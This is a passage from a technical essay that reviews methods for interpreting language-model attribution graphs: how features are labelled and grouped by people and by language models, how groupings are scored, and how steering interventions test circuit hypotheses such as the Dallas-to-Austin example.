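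Weak activations can matter in a graph because an edge is the product of an activation and a weight. A feature with activation 1 and weight 2 has the same effect on a later node as one with activation 10 and weight 0.2. If the first feature was labeled only from passages where its activation is near 10, those passages may have little to do with why it is active in this prompt. The annotator should look for passages where the feature is about as active as it is in the graph.

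A high detection score also doesn't establish that a label explains why a feature is active in a given passage. The scorer uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, whereas an annotator already knows that it is active and wants to know why. With a label such as "Texas", the scorer could correctly reject nearly all the passages where the feature is inactive but miss a third of those where it is active. If there were equal numbers of both, the scorer's accuracy would be about 83%, but the label would give the wrong reason for a third of the feature's activations.

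A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but leave out what the feature does to the output. Liu and colleagues discuss a feature that Neuronpedia calls "Currency and exchange rates". It responds to currency terms, but it promotes words such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Suppose it appeared in a graph for "The peso is the currency of". An annotator might conclude from the label that the feature only represents the topic of the sentence, and group it with other features for money. But it could already be raising the scores of country names, in which case it would belong with the features that produce the answer.

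## How features are grouped, by people and by language models

A graph for the Dallas prompt might contain features for Texas, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma. Even with accurate labels, the best way to group them depends on the question being asked. To explain how the model got to "Austin", an annotator should keep Texas separate but can merge the rest into "other southern states". Keeping all four separate would be better for finding out which wrong answers the model came close to giving. Patel and colleagues, who had a language model group the features, use the first grouping to illustrate the level of detail they wanted.

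### Grouping by hand

A group of features can support one claim about a mechanism but be too coarse for another. When the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the Michael Jordan group includes features that respond to "Michael", an early feature that responds to the full name, and features for other celebrities. This group is enough to show that the name leads to basketball, but it hides the complex set of mechanisms the model seems to use to recognise Jordan.

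Their diagram of 36 + 59 has a similar problem. It puts features that roughly estimate the sum in one box, though some are less precise than others. Ameisen and colleagues struggled to distinguish these levels of precision using only the usual activating passages. They suspect that the problem is worse in graphs of ordinary language. A group called "unknown entity" or "harmful request" may contain features from different layers that each do a specialised job.

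They also tried to automate the grouping. They first clustered features with similar decoder vectors, which write similar things to the residual stream, and separately clustered features by their connections in the graph. Neither method could produce all the kinds of groups they needed, probably because a person switches between these criteria from one group to the next. So they kept grouping by hand, although they call it labour-intensive and think it probably loses information.

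People's habits also affect what they notice. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers who interpreted single features often described the topic of the text, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. In a graph for "The keys on the cabinet", where the model should continue with "are" because "keys" is plural, an annotator who thinks in topics might group the features on "keys" and "cabinet" as household objects and miss the plural. The paper warns that its choice of annotators influenced the results, and that a random sample of people would probably disagree more.

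### Giving the labels to a language model

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that still produced useful groups. They compute graphs of Gemma-2-2B with circuit-tracer and use GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI, for the rest. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads five activating passages and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. It then writes a label of up to five words, usually followed by a short elaboration. On the Dallas prompt, its labels include "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)". The last label is for a feature that responds to "capital" in texts about loans and markets.

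GPT-5 mini groups the features in three stages. It first gets the labels of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. From these it proposes and names groups, leaving out features that seem irrelevant. It then goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each one to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. In a final pass it renames unclear groups, merges equivalent ones, moves misplaced features and drops groups that don't help explain the answer.

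The instructions to GPT-5 mini include many of the judgements that a human annotator would make. It must keep "say Texas" features separate from "Texas" features, and give features that suppress a concept their own group. It should usually keep groups for rival answers, such as the wrong language in a question about languages. It should merge groups that concern a different sense of a word in the prompt, so that "capital" in the financial sense doesn't take up several boxes.

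One questionable rule in the first-stage instruction forbids groups based on grammar "under any circumstances", although the shared instructions make an exception for prompts about grammar. This could lead GPT-5 mini to discard the plural features that matter for "The keys on the cabinet". Patel and colleagues later compared the pipeline with people on 15 prompts, four of which depend on grammar in some way. They report only averages over all 15, so it's unclear whether the rule did any harm.

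The pipeline also doesn't give GPT-5 mini a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. The model has no basis for grouping a feature on one word and leaving it out on another, as the human annotation of the Dallas graph does with feature 15589. It also can't work backwards from the output, as people often do when they trace a circuit.

But it costs only about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with about 585. Even $0.60 is far less than the cost of the one or two hours a researcher can spend on full annotation.

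### The comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 15 annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs in circuit-tracer's demonstration notebook, which don't include the Dallas prompt. They used two tests, each of which starts from a description of a group of features. In feature detection, a language model gets the labels of ten features and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it gets ten passages and must pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

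| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given | not given |

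The top-50 and top-100 conditions give the fairest comparison because their groups are closest in size to the human ones. People and the pipeline score almost the same on text detection. The pipeline scores at least 14 percentage points higher on feature detection, but there are several reasons not to conclude that it groups features better than people do.

A language model labelled every feature in each human group, and a second call to a language model summarised those labels in a new description. The test uses this description instead of the name that people gave the group, so the comparison concerns only which features people put together.

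Feature detection also favours the pipeline, because GPT-5 mini forms its groups by reading feature labels and the test checks whether a model can match labels to groups. People may have grouped the same features because of their passages or edges, which the labels might not reflect. For the three "Digital" features in the acronym example, a description based on labels would probably mention digital technology and not the initial D. The pipeline's advantage disappears in text detection, which depends less on the labels since the judge has to recognise actual passages.

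The wrong answers also differ between conditions. Patel and colleagues draw them from the ungrouped features in the same pruned graph. If a person groups five Texas features and ignores 20 others, those 20 can appear as wrong answers. With about 550 features to draw from, the chance that at least one of the 20 appears among nine wrong answers is about 28%. The judge would then see at least two answers that look right. When the pipeline sorts the whole graph, it groups most of the features that fit somewhere, so the remaining ones are easier to reject.

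This could explain why feature detection in the table stays between 81% and 83% as the pipeline goes from sorting 50 features to 200, then jumps to 93.4% when it sorts them all. The groups in that last condition are much larger, with about 26 features each, so it would be surprising if they were more coherent. It seems more likely that the wrong answers became easier to rule out. Easier wrong answers don't explain the gap between people and the top-50 condition, though, because both leave out similar numbers of features. The pipeline's reliance on labels better explains that gap, and its groups may also be more uniform in meaning.

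Patel and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the judge. When they replaced GPT-5 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, the full pipeline still beat the human groups on feature detection by more than 26 points. But on text detection, both judges scored the human groups higher than the full pipeline, by about one point or less. Changing the judge can't remove the advantage that comes from grouping by labels, because every judge gets the same kind of material.

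Fifteen graphs is also a small sample, and many of the prompts are similar. Three are about Michael Jordan's sport, in different languages, three are analogies about Mexico, two are about which season follows spring, and two are single-digit sums. The annotators made the human annotations as demonstrations, so they had no reason to include every feature that fitted a group.

None of the scores measures whether the pipeline and the people group the same features together, but Patel and colleagues show eight pairs of graphs side by side, and some of the differences are informative. On one of the prompts about seasons, the pipeline has a "say summer" group where the human annotation has a broader one for seasons and times of year. For Michael Jordan in Spanish, the pipeline adds a group for the Spanish-language context. In the French version, it adds a "say football" group, which competes with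 the correct answer. Each of these differences might help a reader, but a person could have seen the same features and left them out to keep the diagram simple.

### State capitals, sums and Wikipedia

A more direct test is to check for a group that researchers already expect to find. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the pruned graph contained features for the state or country, but GPT-5 mini didn't group them. In the remaining case, the pruned graph contained no such features.

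This is good evidence that the pipeline can find a familiar intermediate step, but the task is fairly easy. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the likely answers, so it could guess that Texas links Dallas and Austin. It was instructed to take group names from the labels alone, and it didn't invent a group in the one case where no suitable features existed, but one case is a weak control. A better control would remove the Texas features from many graphs and test whether GPT-5 mini still named a group after Texas. The score also depends only on whether a group has the right name, so a group could count even if some of its features don't belong there.

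The results on arithmetic were much worse. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 groups. A language model classified only 12 of the group names as referring to any mechanism of addition. It classified about 65% as referring to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% as referring to a number to output. For 60 + 90, the groups included "year digits" and "digits and currency".

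Yet these groups scored well on 20 of the graphs, with 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection. Every feature in a "year digits" group can respond to the digits of years, and the reader can still learn nothing from the group about how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This also applies to their comparison with people, which used the same two tests.

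The likely cause is the evidence given to GPT-5 mini. A feature that helps add 6 and 9 may be active on dates and prices in ordinary text, and it is hard to tell from five such passages what the feature does in a sum. Ameisen and colleagues also mislabelled addition features when they relied on such passages.

When grouping takes little effort, researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour in advance. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia in which Gemma-2-2B predicted the next word correctly but not too confidently. (They reported 200 graphs in an abstract submitted to a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, so they probably extended the search later.) After the pipeline had annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 scored each one for things like hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues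 used these scores to select ten graphs for people to review, and two of the ten were interesting.

One of the two graphs was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams are active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model then writes "of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the model might represent a river just to predict "Fork", without planning the words after it. In the other graph, for a sentence about an Academy Award, the groups for animation, documentaries and other film categories were active at the same time.

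Annotating 1,000 graphs at five cents each costs about $50, which is little for two leads worth following. The search doesn't measure how common such graphs are, because nobody reviewed a random sample of the 990 graphs that GPT-5.4 rejected. GPT-5.4 also relied on group names and labels, so it would probably have missed an interesting sum whose groups had names like "year digits".

### Grouping features by what they do

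*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by where their activation comes from and which outputs they affect, and uses language models only to describe the resulting groups. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead compares how features respond to a set of related prompts. *ADAG* mostly experiments with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B rather than transcoder features, but its grouping method would work for either.

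They object that the usual evidence is too local. Activating passages draw attention to the word where a feature is active, and promoted tokens show only the feature's direct effect on the next word. To check how much this misses, they sampled 128 neurons from every layer and traced what made each one active. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often affect words further on. In more than half of cases, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. These experiments leave out the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the attribution in later layers, so they cover only the influence of actual words.

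Arora and colleagues therefore give each feature an attribution profile, made up of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

$$\text{in}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = a\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation, $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th word of the prompt, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate answer. The first list shows how much each word contributed to the feature's activation, and the second shows how much the feature contributed to each answer. Both lists include effects that pass through other features, which an edge in an attribution graph excludes.

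Two features belong together if both lists are similar. For each prompt, the program computes the cosine similarity of the two input lists, $s_{\text{in}}$, and of the two output lists, $s_{\text{out}}$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites. The program sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

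If $s_{\text{in}}$ is 0.9 and $s_{\text{out}}$ is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If $s_{\text{out}}$ is negative, $S$ is zero. This matters when one neuron promotes "Austin" and another inhibits it in response to the same words. They have similar inputs, but if they were grouped together, the effects of suppressing the group would partly cancel out.

The program averages $S$ over all the prompts where both features appear, then applies spectral clustering. This method treats features as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar features, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It turns the similarities into a matrix, the normalised graph Laplacian, whose eigenvectors give each feature a position in a space with few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then groups features that are close together in that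 space.

People still choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues use 64 for the capitals prompts and 256 for addition. This choice has much the same effect as deciding whether to merge the southern states, so the system isn't quite as automatic as the description "fully automated" implies.

To justify the design, they compared several clustering methods on the capitals prompts. At 64 groups, their method put almost no pairs of neurons with completely opposite effects in the same group, compared with 10.3% of pairs when they applied k-means directly to the profiles. It also avoided putting most neurons in one group. However, the groups weren't very distinct, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated. One alternative reached 0.27 but produced groups much less even in size. None of these measures compares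 the clusters with groups that people made.

### Describing the groups

Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions of groups with a language model's. They used eight groups that they had picked by hand for the Dallas prompt in their earlier paper on neurons. The expert and the model saw the same examples, and each described what activates every group and which answers it affects. Arora and colleagues scored the descriptions with the simulation test used for single labels, except that the scoring model predicted a group's profile.

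| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| location | 0.618 | 0.771 | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.846 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
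| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The expert and the model did about equally well on inputs overall, though the expert did better on all three "say" groups. On outputs, the model did better seven times and tied once. This seems to reverse what Ameisen and colleagues had generally found a year earlier, that human labels for single features were more reliable than automated ones.

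But the expert wrote one description per group, while the model wrote 20 and only the best counted. Picking the best of 20 raises the model's score even if it is no better than the expert on average. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best of 20 will on average be about 0.17 above a typical attempt, which is as large as the model's advantage on outputs. The real spread may be smaller, but Arora and colleagues report that going from 5 attempts to 20 improved the input descriptions substantially. A typical single attempt would therefore probably have scored below the expert on inputs.

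Someone who only wants good descriptions can reasonably let a model try 20 times, since the extra attempts take few resources. To test whether the model is better than a person at interpreting the groups, researchers would have to choose the best attempt on some prompts, score it on others, and recruit more than one expert. Having people judge the output descriptions would also help, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored them.

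When Arora and colleagues ran the whole system on the capitals prompts, some groups had effects that matched their names. Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. Switching off a group called "capital city first token" makes it answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowers "Austin" to 52.7% and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Of the 25 groups they tested, 22 had little effect on this prompt, leaving "Austin" above 94%.

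The "Dallas Texas" group, however, combines two concepts that the researchers had put in different groups by hand, and keeping them apart shows that the model takes two steps. Attribution profiles have trouble separating the two because they connect each feature directly to the words of the prompt and to the final answers. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron may both get their input from the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles look alike even if one activates the other. Adding prompts about Houston might not separate them either, since the similarity score leaves out prompts where only one of the two is active. An annotator could check the edges between the neurons in such a group to see whether it contains two steps.

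The paper lists the groups more than once, and some names change between lists. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in another, and cluster 0 is named both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals". The language model that writes the final names may have been given different examples each time, but a reader with only one list would get a different idea of what a group does depending on which list it was. Some of the longer descriptions also contain clear errors. The one for the inputs of "Dallas Texas" gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

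On addition, grouping by effect works better than grouping by label. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found groups that follow rules about the answer. One group, "sums near 42", is active when the answer is close to 42 or 142, and another is active when the answer is even. Patel and colleagues couldn't recover rules of this kind from labels. The studies used different models, and one used neurons while the other used transcoder features, so the grouping method may not account for all of the difference. It's also unclear how much any one of these groups contributes. For 18 + 24, switching off or doubling a single group didn't change the model's top answer.

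### Whether two people would make the same groups

All these comparisons use one human annotation per graph as the standard. Its quality depends on whether a second person would have grouped the features similarly. No published study seems to have compared the groups that different people make when they independently annotate the same attribution graph.

The nearest equivalent is a simpler task in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. Two annotators independently sorted attribution analyses into three kinds of outcome. On 21 cases from an instruction-following benchmark, they agreed 71.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.0% to 86.2%). After they discussed the definitions, agreement on outcomes was 88.2%. Annotators grouping features without shared instructions would probably agree less, because they have far more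 to decide, including the features, the number of groups and the names.

The Rand index measures agreement between two groupings as the fraction of pairs of features that both groupings treat the same way, either together or apart. The names of the groups don't matter. Suppose one annotator divides six features into 123 and 456, and another divides them into 12, 34 and 56. Both put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both keep another eight pairs apart. They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.67.

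That sounds respectable, but two random groupings would also agree on many pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. The first annotator puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 3 together, so chance alone would lead them to share $6 \times 3 / 15 = 1.2$ pairs on average. They actually share 2. The formula takes the average of 6 and 3, which is 4.5, as the maximum:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{2 - 1.2}{4.5 - 1.2} \approx 0.24$$

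A value of 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these two annotators agree only slightly.

The correction matters even more in a real graph, because annotators leave most features out. Suppose two people each sort 35 of 585 features into seven groups of five, and each feature they leave out counts as its own group. Each person then puts 70 of the 170,820 possible pairs together. Even if they had no pair in common, their Rand index would be above 0.999, while the adjusted index would be about 0. It would be clearer to report how much the annotators' chosen features overlap and, separately, the adjusted index for the features they both grouped.

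A low adjusted index doesn't always mean that two people disagree about the mechanism. If one annotator groups features as 123 and 456 and another groups them as 12, 3, 45 and 6, the index is only 0.38, although the second annotator only makes finer distinctions. This would happen if one person merged the southern states and the other kept them apart. One could check for this by counting how many pairs in the finer grouping are also together in the coarser one. In this example, all of them are. The annotators should also answer the same question, or differences in purpose will look like differences in judgement.

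The same measures would show whether a language model groups the same graph consistently across runs. Patel and colleagues repeated each test question with five random seeds, which varies the scoring but not the grouping. Running their pipeline ten times on one graph would cost between 50 cents and $6, depending on the graph's size. To measure agreement between people, a second annotator could regroup the 15 demonstration graphs without having seen the existing groups. This would take 15 to 30 hours, at one to two hours per graph.

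## Testing a circuit hypothesis by changing the model's activations

Two annotators could group features identically and both be wrong about what the groups do. To test a hypothesis about a group's role, researchers change its features' activations in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is called an intervention, or steering.

### From a group to a prediction

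The researcher first predicts what should happen if the hypothesis is right. For the Texas group in the Dallas graph, suppressing the features should make "Austin" less likely. Suppressing them while activating California features should make the model answer "Sacramento". The prediction should also cover what stays the same. If the model represents the state separately from the kind of answer it needs, it should still name a capital when the Texas features are suppressed.

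The library by Hanna and colleagues takes four numbers for each change: the layer, position, feature index and new activation. The node's identifier contains the first three, so the researcher only has to choose the activation. The library returns the new next-token scores and the new activations of the other features, so the researcher can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

Researchers usually multiply the original activation $a$ by a factor $M$. This changes the output of each MLP layer that the feature writes to by

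$$\Delta y = (M-1)\,a\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction for that layer. If the activation is 5, switching the feature off ($M=0$) changes the output by $-5d$. Using $M=-4$ changes it by $-25d$, which is five times as much.

Hanna and colleagues used these larger changes in their Dallas test. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, and "Sacramento" wasn't among its five most likely next tokens. Afterwards, the probabilities were 30.3% for "Sacramento", 11.2% for "San" and 8.7% for "Austin". "San" begins the names of several Californian cities, so some of the effect may come from a general association with California rather than from looking up its capital.

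Another test suppressed a group of features for Spanish text. Gemma-2-2B normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish features set to −2 times their usual values, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The output switched to English but was still about basketball, as one would expect if the model represents language and topic separately.

Unpredicted results are easy to overinterpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. One possible explanation is that the model used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the features for the 9 instead should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to take this sort of numerology "with a grain of salt".

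### Three ways to apply the change

Changing a feature affects the input to every later layer, and the methods differ in how much they let those layers respond. They also have to avoid counting an effect twice, a particular risk with cross-layer transcoders. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model its contribution to layer 3 results partly from its contribution to layer 2. If the program adds a change at layer 2 and another at layer 3 while the model runs, the first change already produces part of the effect at layer 3, and the second adds that part again.

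Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers once and holding them fixed. The layers after the range run normally. Iterative patching, the default in the library by Hanna and colleagues, recalculates the features inside the range as their inputs change, so it includes their knock-on effects. The library also offers direct-effects patching. Hanna and colleagues don't describe this option, but they define a direct effect as the effect one node has on another without any feature in between.

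| Method | What can respond to the change | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | No feature in between | Whether the program calculated an edge correctly | Agreement is nearly guaranteed |
| Constrained | Layers after the chosen range | Later steps of a path | The result depends on the range |
| Iterative | Features inside the range too | The total effect on the answer | Errors build up from layer to layer |

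Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting "Austin". If a researcher holds attention fixed and suppresses A, B's activation will almost certainly fall. The edge from A to B already describes a fixed linear effect, so confirming it reveals little about how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the effects on C and on the answer as the real test.

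The range of layers affects the result. Suppose A is in layer 4, B in layer 10 and C in layer 18. If the range ends at layer 9, B and C can both respond to the change in A. If it ends at layer 20, the program has fixed the MLP outputs through which B and C would pass on that change. Suppressing A would then have a smaller effect on "Austin", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that B and C don't matter.

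Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the answer at all, but it exaggerates the typical effect. It would be better to choose the range from the graph before running the test, or to report the results for every range.

Constrained patching is the best of the three methods for testing a path. But applying any of them to a whole group on a single prompt does not test the claims about shared role, completeness and generality.

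### The Dallas demonstration on Neuronpedia

Lin used Neuronpedia's steering tool to test the Dallas graph in August 2025. When he suppressed the "capital" group, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature, which wasn't in the original graph, made the model answer "Sacramento".

In the first two results, the model's errors correspond to the features that Lin suppressed. The model still gets the state right but no longer gives its capital when Lin suppresses the "capital" features, and it gives the capital of the wrong state when Lin suppresses the "Texas" features. If steering had simply damaged the model, we would expect the errors to be less related to the suppressed features.

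Each result is weaker evidence on its own. "Texas" may already have been a likely answer. In the test by Hanna and colleagues, which used a differently worded prompt, it ranked fourth before any change, with a probability of 4.1%. Making "Austin" less likely could therefore be enough to bring "Texas" close to the top. "Albany" fits the hypothesis, but so would dozens of other capitals, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which state should replace Texas.

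"Sacramento" is a more specific result, but the California feature might raise the score of "Sacramento" directly, without using the model's "say a capital" features. For this kind of steering, Lin recommends features from later layers, which are more likely to have such a direct effect. One could check this by adding the same feature to the prompt "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the feature represents the state, but may answer "Sacramento" again if the feature mainly promotes that word.

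Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" but says they don't prove the hypothesis. The results are good evidence that the model has separate features for the state and for the kind of answer. They are weaker evidence for the order of the steps and don't rule out the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that other researchers found alongside the route through Texas. The demonstration also had no control, such as suppressing the same number of unrelated features.

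### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo ran controlled tests on a much larger scale, using groups of features that a program forms by fixed rules. In their method, called probe prompting, a language model generates four or five related prompts from the original. These probes mention the same concepts in different positions. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program then records where each feature is active on the original prompt and on the probes.

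The probes help with features that are hard to interpret from one prompt. Feature 74108 of layer 20 is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", and its highest activation is on "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that it helps the model to say "capital".

The program summarises each feature's behaviour in seven numbers, called its cross-prompt activation signature. They include the share of probes on which the feature peaks at the same word, and how much more strongly it responds to function words, such as "is" and "the", than to content words. Another is sparsity, the difference between the feature's peak and mean activation, divided by the peak. A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 6 has a sparsity of 0.4, which means it is active on much of the prompt.

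The program checks the following rules in order and applies the first one that fits:

| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Peaks on one word, in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say X | Peaks on function words in at least 90% of active probes, responds to them much more strongly than to content words, and is in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Median sparsity is below 0.45 | (capital) related |
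| Semantic concept | Is in layers 0 to 3, or responds mainly to content words | A related content word |

Features that fit none of these rules stay ungrouped. The program groups the rest by role and name. To name a "Say X" feature, it looks for a content word within seven tokens of the function word. For the Dallas prompt, it made eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)".

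Because the rules are fixed, an annotator can see exactly why a feature is in a group, but the names can still be wrong. One feature labelled "Say (founder)" is most active at the end of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where the next word should be the founder's name. "Say who founded the company" would fit that example better than "Say the word 'founder'".

Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules on a few pilot graphs. They list the lack of a formal sensitivity test as a limitation, although their appendix reports that moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the role assignments. The roles are therefore fairly stable, but they may or may not be the best categories. When they used clustering algorithms to look for natural groups in the signatures, they found between 8 and 13 groups. The method also depends on a list of 87 English function words,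 and it gave incoherent results on a French prompt until they added French words.

### Swapping one answer for another

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer one question as if it were another. For example, to change the answer from Sacramento to Austin, they took the prompt about Oakland, suppressed the groups for Oakland, California and Sacramento, and activated those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. They did this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. They also tested pairs of fictional characters, products and paintings, for which the model has to name the author, the company's founder or the painter's first name.

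For each pair, they tried all seven combinations of three kinds of group: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The default strength was −2 for the groups they suppressed and 20 for the groups they activated. If that failed, a program tried other strengths, first from a list of seven between 0.1 and 20 and then up to six more. The pair counted as a success if any attempt worked.

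The definition of success was also generous, since an attempt counted if the target answer, or sometimes only a distinctive word from it, appeared anywhere in the generated text. For instance, when they tried to replace the painter of *La Grande Jatte* with the painter of *Water Lilies*, the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely, but the attempt counted as a success. The control conditions used the same definition, so this affects the success rates more than the comparison with the controls.

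One control used random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number of features in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, adding them until their combined influence matched that of the groups.

| Questions | Pairs | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
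| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The results for state capitals and authors are strong. For painters, the influence control covers only 56 pairs, on which the automatic groups succeeded 9 times and the most influential features 4 times. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the conference listing, says that the groups had the predicted effect in all four domains, which overstates the painting results. Birardi and Paulo themselves call that domain weak, because a name like "Claude" has many associations outside painting and error nodes are more common in the painting graphs.

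Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Another table gives a success rate of 50.0% for company founders, apparently for the same pairs. For state capitals, one table gives random features a 4.6% success rate at the default strength, but only 0.7% when each pair gets the best of three random sets and a search over strengths. A best result can't be worse than the average, so the two numbers must have been scored differently or one must be wrong. Neither inconsistency is large enough to change the overall result.

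The controls also show that removing the original answer isn't enough to support a circuit hypothesis. With all three kinds of group at the default strength, the automatic groups removed the original answer for 92.8% of state pairs, and random features removed it for 83.4%. In the other three domains, random features removed it more often than the groups did. Far fewer changes make a model output "Sacramento" than stop it from outputting "Austin". The specific answers that replaced "Austin" in Lin's demonstration are therefore better evidence than its disappearance.

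Even a successful swap may be weak evidence of the steps the model used to reach its answer. A group such as "Say (Austin)" contains features that seem to promote "Austin", so amplifying them could produce that answer even if the model never used a Texas step. Swapping the state groups is a better test. Swapping them alone redirected 24.1% of the state pairs, compared with 19.8% for the capital groups and 43.6% for both together.

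Changing the city groups alone worked for only 8.3% of pairs. If the city's features activate the state's, changing the city should change the answer too. These tests therefore support the step from the state to the capital better than the step from the city to the state. The model may keep retrieving information about the original city because its name is still in the prompt.

### Choosing the best setting for each pair

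Trying several settings for each pair raises the success rate even if the groups are no better. The next table shows by how much. The first column uses the intermediate and answer groups for every pair, the second uses the best of the seven combinations for each pair, and the third adds the search over strengths.

| Questions | One combination | Best of seven | Best of seven and best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
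| State capitals | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Authors | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Company founders | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Painters' first names | 1.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

With one combination, most of the success remains for authors, but the rate for state capitals falls from 72.8% to 43.6%, and only one of the 90 painter pairs still works. The first column is the more useful one for predicting whether steering will work on a new pair without trying every setting. Its rates may still be slightly too high, since picking this combination required seeing the results.

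Birardi and Paulo tried fewer control sets than combinations of the groups: for each state pair, they tried three random sets and one set of influential features, but seven combinations of the groups. This difference can't explain why the groups did better than random features. If each random set worked for 4.6% of state pairs, the higher of the two reported rates, seven sets could work for at most 32% of pairs, well below the 69.8% for the groups at the same strength. The influence control is harder to judge because it used only one set per pair.

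### The automatic and human Dallas groups

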